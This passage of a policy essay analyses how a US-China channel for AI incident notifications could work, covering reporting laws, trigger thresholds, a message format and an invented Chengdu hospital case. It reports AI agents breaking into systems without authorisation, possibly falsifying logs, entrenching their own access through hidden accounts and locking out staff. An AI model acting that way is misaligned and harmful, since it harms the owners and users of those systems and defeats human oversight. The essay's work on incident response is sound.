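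Neither law would therefore require anyone to report the theft of even the most capable model's weights, as long as nobody was hurt. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal would not qualify either. The Hugging Face intrusion might qualify if the agents falsified logs that OpenAI itself relied on, but the company could still be disputing this when the reporting deadline passed.

The 24-hour rule has a similar gap. It applies to a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but a loss of control isn't a critical safety incident until it has injured someone. On a literal reading, a company whose agent had just locked a hospital's patient records would have no duty to report it until a patient was harmed.

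Both laws also bind only developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a bank that runs an agent on someone else's model has no duty to report, and neither does a testing contractor such as Irregular. In both states, members of the public may also file reports, so a research group that found traces of a stray agent could use the same form.

The starting point for a deadline matters as much as its length. California's 15-day limit runs from discovery, which may come months after the incident, although a State Assembly committee analysis describes it as running from the incident itself. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August, so if the breach had qualified, a report would have been due by 27 August in California and by 15 August under New York's rule. OpenAI sent its email to Australia on 10 September.

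Neither New York nor California has to pass the incident reports it receives to the federal government. New York's office may share them with "other governmental entities" after weighing the severity of the incident, continuing risks and the need to coordinate. California's officials may also share reports. An American company could therefore obey both laws, and report to Brussels as well, without the federal officials running an incident channel hearing about the incident. New York's law offers a way to fix this. If a federal reporting rule is at least as strict, the state may let companies comply by following that rule, as long as they send New York a copy of the report at the same time. Congress or a federal agency could then create one report that served everyone.

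The European rules come closer to what a channel needs. Under the code of practice, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including stolen weights), ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Each period begins when the company learns that its model was involved. It is less clear how far these duties apply when an unreleased model behaves in unintended ways during an internal test in California, as happened in July.

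China's measures set the shortest reporting deadlines, but they mainly cover organisations whose own networks have been harmed. A Chinese hospital would have to report within hours if a foreign AI agent got into its records, but a Chinese company whose agent got into a hospital in Ohio might have no incident of its own to report.

Because the two reporting systems don't match, Beijing may know the same morning that an American AI agent has done damage in China, while Washington may have to wait to hear from a company that has no duty to report it. Under present rules, the channel's first real message could easily be a clarification request from Beijing that nobody in Washington could answer.

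### Where to set the threshold

Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the United States and China still lack shared criteria for when an incident warrants notice, according to EconoTimes's summary of his article. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investment fund's founder asking whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

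Experts have proposed different triggers. Triolo's likely trigger, unauthorised access by an AI agent to internet resources in either country, requires no harm. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that the two sides would probably focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a hospital having to close because an AI system attacked it by accident. His colleague Melanie Sisson divides incidents into research accidents and deliberate attacks, a distinction more useful for deciding who should handle a message than when to send it.

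The Chinese proposals mostly define which subjects to cover. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises several from May 2026. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University wants communication mechanisms for AI incidents and talks on terminology. The talks would have to come first if both governments are to mean the same thing by "incident". Cai Cuihong of Fudan lists cyberattacks, AI-enabled fraud, loss of control over autonomous systems and threats to critical infrastructure, but she warns against using AI security as a reason to restrict open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, includes terrorist misuse and deepfakes. Fraud and deepfakes are so common that they would overwhelm an urgent line, though they would suit the policy dialogue.

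Suppose, for illustration, that agents make 3,000 unauthorised entries a year across the Pacific, and that six of those entries could close a hospital or something equally important.

| Trigger | Urgent messages a year | Share that matter | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any unauthorised access | 3,000, or about 8 a day | 1 in 500 | Possibly before the harm |
| Serious harm | 6 at most | All | After the harm |
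| Access that is still continuing, or could resume, in a system that people's safety depends on | 150, or about 3 a week | 1 in 25 | Often before the harm |

With the first trigger, a duty officer would see a serious case about once every two months and might well skim it. The second would produce no notices until something terrible had happened, and by then the affected government would already know. The third assumes that 5 per cent of entries involve sensitive systems. The other 2,850 entries could go into a routine weekly list of about 55, which would let officials look for patterns and keep the line in regular use, as routine notices do for the nuclear risk reduction centres.

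The third trigger also has a weakness, because the sender may not know what kind of system its agent has entered. An address that looks like a statistics site may connect to patient records. When in doubt, a government should send the alert and downgrade it later. The two governments should also add stolen weights to the urgent list, since Gomez and colleagues' framework would call for escalating a leak even if no harm had occurred.

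Existing severity scales are only partly helpful because most of them grade damage already done. Perset and Aranda's OECD paper separates incidents, serious incidents and disasters, which overwhelm a community's ability to cope, though it also has a category for serious hazards. China's measures have four grades, based on factors such as how long a service was down, how many people's data leaked and how much money was lost. A loss of 5 million yuan, about $700,000, is enough for the second-lowest grade, at which reporting becomes compulsory. California's $1 billion threshold is more than a thousand times higher. The two figures serve different purposes, but officials who had worked only under China's system would have a very different idea of "serious" from those who had worked only under California's.

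The European code has no formal severity scale, but its deadlines work like one, with two days to report an infrastructure failure and ten to report a death. This order suits a warning system because, although a death is worse than most power cuts, a warning can prevent more harm when a failure is still spreading. The nuclear scale, INES, turned out to be a poor guide to urgency because reliable ratings came late. An AI channel could manage without a severity scale in the first message if senders had to state whether the event was continuing and what might fail next.

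### The first message

California's form collects the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description and whether the model was in internal use. It doesn't cover whose system was affected or whether the incident is still going on, two things a foreign government would want to know first. China's form collects much more, including a preliminary cause, clues about the attacker and any help needed.

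A minimal notification could have seven parts. The examples come from an invented case in which an American company's test agent gets into a hospital in Chengdu.

1. What happened: "An AI agent under test entered a hospital network without permission."
2. When: "First known access at 02:00 UTC on Saturday."
3. Systems affected: "One server, at this address. We have not checked others."
4. Whether it continues: "The company stopped the agent at 05:00 UTC. The password it used still works."
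5. Action taken: "The company is preserving the agent's logs."
6. Help asked: "Please tell the hospital to change the password, and tell us whether patients are affected."
7. What the sender is withholding: "The model's name and the purpose of the test."

The message leaves out the cause, which the sender probably won't know yet, and any apology or admission of liability, which lawyers would have to review. The last part of the message, which admits that something is missing, is unusual but useful. The recipient knows what to ask about, and the sender looks less dishonest when the other side learns what was left out.

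The system should automatically issue a numbered receipt so that the two governments don't argue over whether an email arrived, as they did over Starlink. Corrections to earlier messages can use the same number.

### A Saturday morning in Chengdu

The agent gets into the hospital's systems at 10 am on Saturday in Chengdu, which is 6 pm on Friday in California and 9 pm in Washington. The company had asked it to compare the prices of medical scanners, and it logged in with a hospital employee's password that it found in a leaked file. At 11 am it changes the settings of the records database to keep its own access, and the doctors lose theirs and switch to paper.

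By noon the hospital has told its regulator and the police. If they grade the incident as major, the regulator must inform the national internet regulator and the police ministry within another half-hour. At this point, Chinese officials know only that software at an American address has disabled a hospital.

At 12.30 pm the company's monitoring flags odd traffic, and an engineer stops the agent at 1 pm. Staff spend two hours identifying the server's owner. The company probably has no duty to report under the state laws, because nobody is known to be hurt. But suppose a federal rule requires a call within two hours of stopping an agent in a foreign system. The company calls the domestic agency at 3 pm Chengdu time, which is 2 am in Washington.

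An engineer at the agency checks the address with the company. The American duty officer sends the seven-part notification at 4 pm. She doesn't need a minister's permission, because the governments agreed the format in advance and the message contains no claims about blame. Her Chinese counterpart passes the password and the address to the hospital's engineers at 4.30. They lock the agent's account and have the records back by 6 pm.

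At 5 pm, during the repairs, they find a second hidden account that the notification didn't mention. Beijing sends a clarification request asking whether the agent created it. The company searches its logs and confirms at 8 pm that the agent did. If the answer had been no, the hospital might have had a second intruder, and Beijing would have had good reason to doubt the rest of the notification.

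Then the hospital reports that a patient has died after staff could not see an allergy record. Both duty officers inform their leaders' offices. The leaders still face a grieving family and an angry public, but they start from two versions of events that agree on the address, the times and the second account. They don't yet have proof that nobody ordered the intrusion. Whether they get it depends on what the company is willing to show, for the reasons given in the credibility calculation.

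The case is optimistic in two places. First, the company noticed within hours, whereas OpenAI's monitoring took eight days to raise an alarm about Hugging Face. With a similar delay, Beijing would ask first, and the American duty officer would have to find out on a Friday night which of several developers had used the address. She would need a list of people to call. New York's law requires each large developer to name three contacts to answer inquiries from the state office or other government bodies.

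Second, the Chinese officer acted at once. Under the 48-hour procedure that China uses for some military calls, the reply would have come on Monday afternoon. Triolo thinks the job needs dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. These staff would also need standing permission to pass on a password warning without waiting for a political decision.

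### Theft, chips and the threat of sanctions

In July 2026, days after the Hugging Face attack became public, American officials accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, and Scott Bessent warned of sanctions. Reuters reported that analysts feared this could wreck the planned AI talks. Triolo said Beijing's retaliation had "the potential to scuttle" both the talks and the leaders' September meeting, depending on how many Chinese companies Washington punished and how. Beijing was already considering limits on foreign access to Chinese models.

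The officials still talked in Manhattan twelve days after the September advisory accused six Chinese companies, and Xi's visit still produced the agreement on the channel. The November summit also went ahead despite new chip restrictions. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China's account of the summit included a promise of more cooperation on AI.

Triolo warned about broad punishment of Chinese companies, not accusations alone, so these events don't refute him. Both presidents also wanted to meet. According to NDTV, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero thinks Beijing has an incentive to preserve its relationship with Trump because it sees his administration as divided over the chip curbs. Duty officers need something more dependable than these political incentives.

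One argument for a single channel is that the sender may not know what kind of incident it is reporting. When an unknown program copies a huge file from an American laboratory to a server in Shanghai, the cause could be a spy stealing weights, a runaway agent copying itself or an engineer's mistake. If thefts and accidents have separate channels, the sender has to classify the event before investigating it. A single channel would also carry more regular traffic and lead to fewer disputes over jurisdiction.

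The argument for separate channels is that if one line carries both safety alerts and accusations, its Chinese staff will treat every message as possible preparation for a sanctions case. Many in Beijing also don't accept that distillation is an offence. In *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, Xiao describes it as a widely used technique with an ambiguous legal status, and objects to using security as a tool of exclusion.

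The case of Z.AI shows how a line that carried both cyber incidents and distillation claims could become awkward. According to Reuters, Hugging Face used Z.AI's GLM-5.2 model to contain the attack by OpenAI's agents because the safety restrictions on closed American models got in the way. Less than two months later, US agencies named Z.AI among the companies they accused of distillation. An American official might have needed the company's help with an intrusion while a colleague was preparing an accusation against it.

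The negotiators appear to see the difference. 최's *미중, 선전 APEC계기 AI 협력 틀 구축 논의, 기술패권 경쟁 속 실무협의* relayed a mid-October South China Morning Post report in which people familiar with the talks described joint handling of incidents and wider economic cooperation on AI as separate tasks. They hoped to finish a basic framework for crisis response before Shenzhen and settle the operating details later. The governments were also considering a standing body that would include researchers and companies.

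The best arrangement is probably a single urgent line for incidents still in progress, with separate offices handling the follow-up. The urgent line would take reports of model weights that are leaving a laboratory, or of an AI agent that has taken over another party's chips. A claim that a company distilled a model last spring, or rented servers in Thailand, would go to trade officials or the courts. The duty officers on the urgent line would have no power to discuss sanctions and no duty to collect evidence for them. Officials would also apply Sisson's distinction between accidents and attacks in the follow-up. The two militaries would keep their own line.

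This only works if Beijing believes in the separation. That is harder to believe when Bessent leads the AI dialogue and has also threatened the sanctions. Moving the duty officers to a department that doesn't write the sanctions lists would help more than a promise.

### What the sender risks

A notification can reveal a capability. If an American AI agent got into the Chengdu hospital through a previously unknown software flaw, an honest notification would show Beijing that the model can find such flaws. It would also disclose the flaw, which may exist in American hospitals too. Chinese rules in force since 2021 require makers of network products to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days, and American officials suspect that Chinese intelligence services see those reports. Chinese officials have similar suspicions because American agencies keep some flaws secret for their own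 use.

Yet the flaw may be what the other side most needs to know. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute writes that Anthropic's Mythos model changed minds in Beijing, where officials worry that American companies will build powerful cyber tools, deny them to China and leave Chinese networks exposed. She thinks this gives China an incentive to support a protocol on cyber escalation and crisis communication. Triolo, in the same forum, suggests that Washington consider extending defensive help to China. A practical compromise would be for the notifying government to tell the maker of the faulty software first, and to give the other government only the steps for blocking the intruder until a fix is ready. EconoTimes reports that Chan also expects cooperation to start with technical information that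 isn't sensitive.

Clarification requests carry a different risk because they reveal what the victim's defenders can detect, and sometimes how. If Washington learned of an intrusion from an informant, it may prefer to wait until evidence of the intrusion appears in the victim's own logs, and then ask about that evidence.

The companies face the most immediate consequences of disclosure. After the summer's disclosures, House Democrats wrote to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic demanding an explanation, and fifteen Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, according to the newsletter Sentinel. These are reasonable responses to break-ins, but they may make the next company less willing to disclose one.

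New York's penalties are too small to offset this. The state can seek at most $1 million for a first failure to report and $3 million for each later violation. Suppose disclosure would cost a company $50 million in legal fees, lost customers and delays. By the same reasoning as for a government hiding an outbreak, and counting only the first fine, the company saves money by reporting only if the chance of discovery is above 50/51, or about 98 per cent. The loss of trust after a cover-up would lower that figure, but the fine probably still wouldn't determine whether the company reports.

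### Protecting what the sender shares

California and New York both exempt incident reports from public-records requests, and New York also exempts copies it sends to other government bodies. The public will see only anonymised summaries, which begin in 2027 in California, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, and in 2028 in New York. Neither law provides for passing a report to a foreign government. A federal rule would have to specify who may do that and whether the company can object.

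Triolo told VOA that whether the channel survived tense periods would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. The sender also fears what the receiving government will do, so secrecy alone wouldn't be enough. The two governments could promise not to use a notification, or anything they learned only from it, as grounds for sanctions or prosecution. Civil aviation has a similar principle. Under International Civil Aviation Organization rules, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, and any inquiry into blame must be separate.

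A promise of this kind has weaknesses. The receiving government can claim that it already knew, and the sender can rarely prove otherwise. The White House can't bind Congress or state attorneys general. The promise also mustn't become an amnesty, or companies would report early to escape the consequences of careless testing, which is roughly what Chinese critics of hotlines fear. It should therefore protect only the message, so that the event can still be investigated using other evidence. A government that broke the promise wouldn't face a court, but other governments would probably stop sending it messages.

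Regular test messages take less effort and have few drawbacks. A test that only checks for a receipt shows only that the equipment works. A more useful test would send a short invented incident at an inconvenient hour, such as late on a Friday, and measure how long a qualified engineer takes to reply. Officials would have to mark it clearly as a test, because in 1979 an unmarked training program showed American warning officers a false Soviet missile attack.

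Xiao Qian has also proposed "joint or parallel scenario exercises". Parallel exercises suit rivals better at first. Each government would run the same script at home, perhaps the Chengdu case, and the two would then compare only when their officials decided to send a notice, answer one or call a leader. Neither would see the other's networks. If the American team took nine hours to find the right company, or the Chinese team needed two days to approve a reply, both governments would learn of the delay before a real incident. A joint exercise would test the actual link between the duty officers, but each side might hold back to avoid showing the other how it behaves under pressure.
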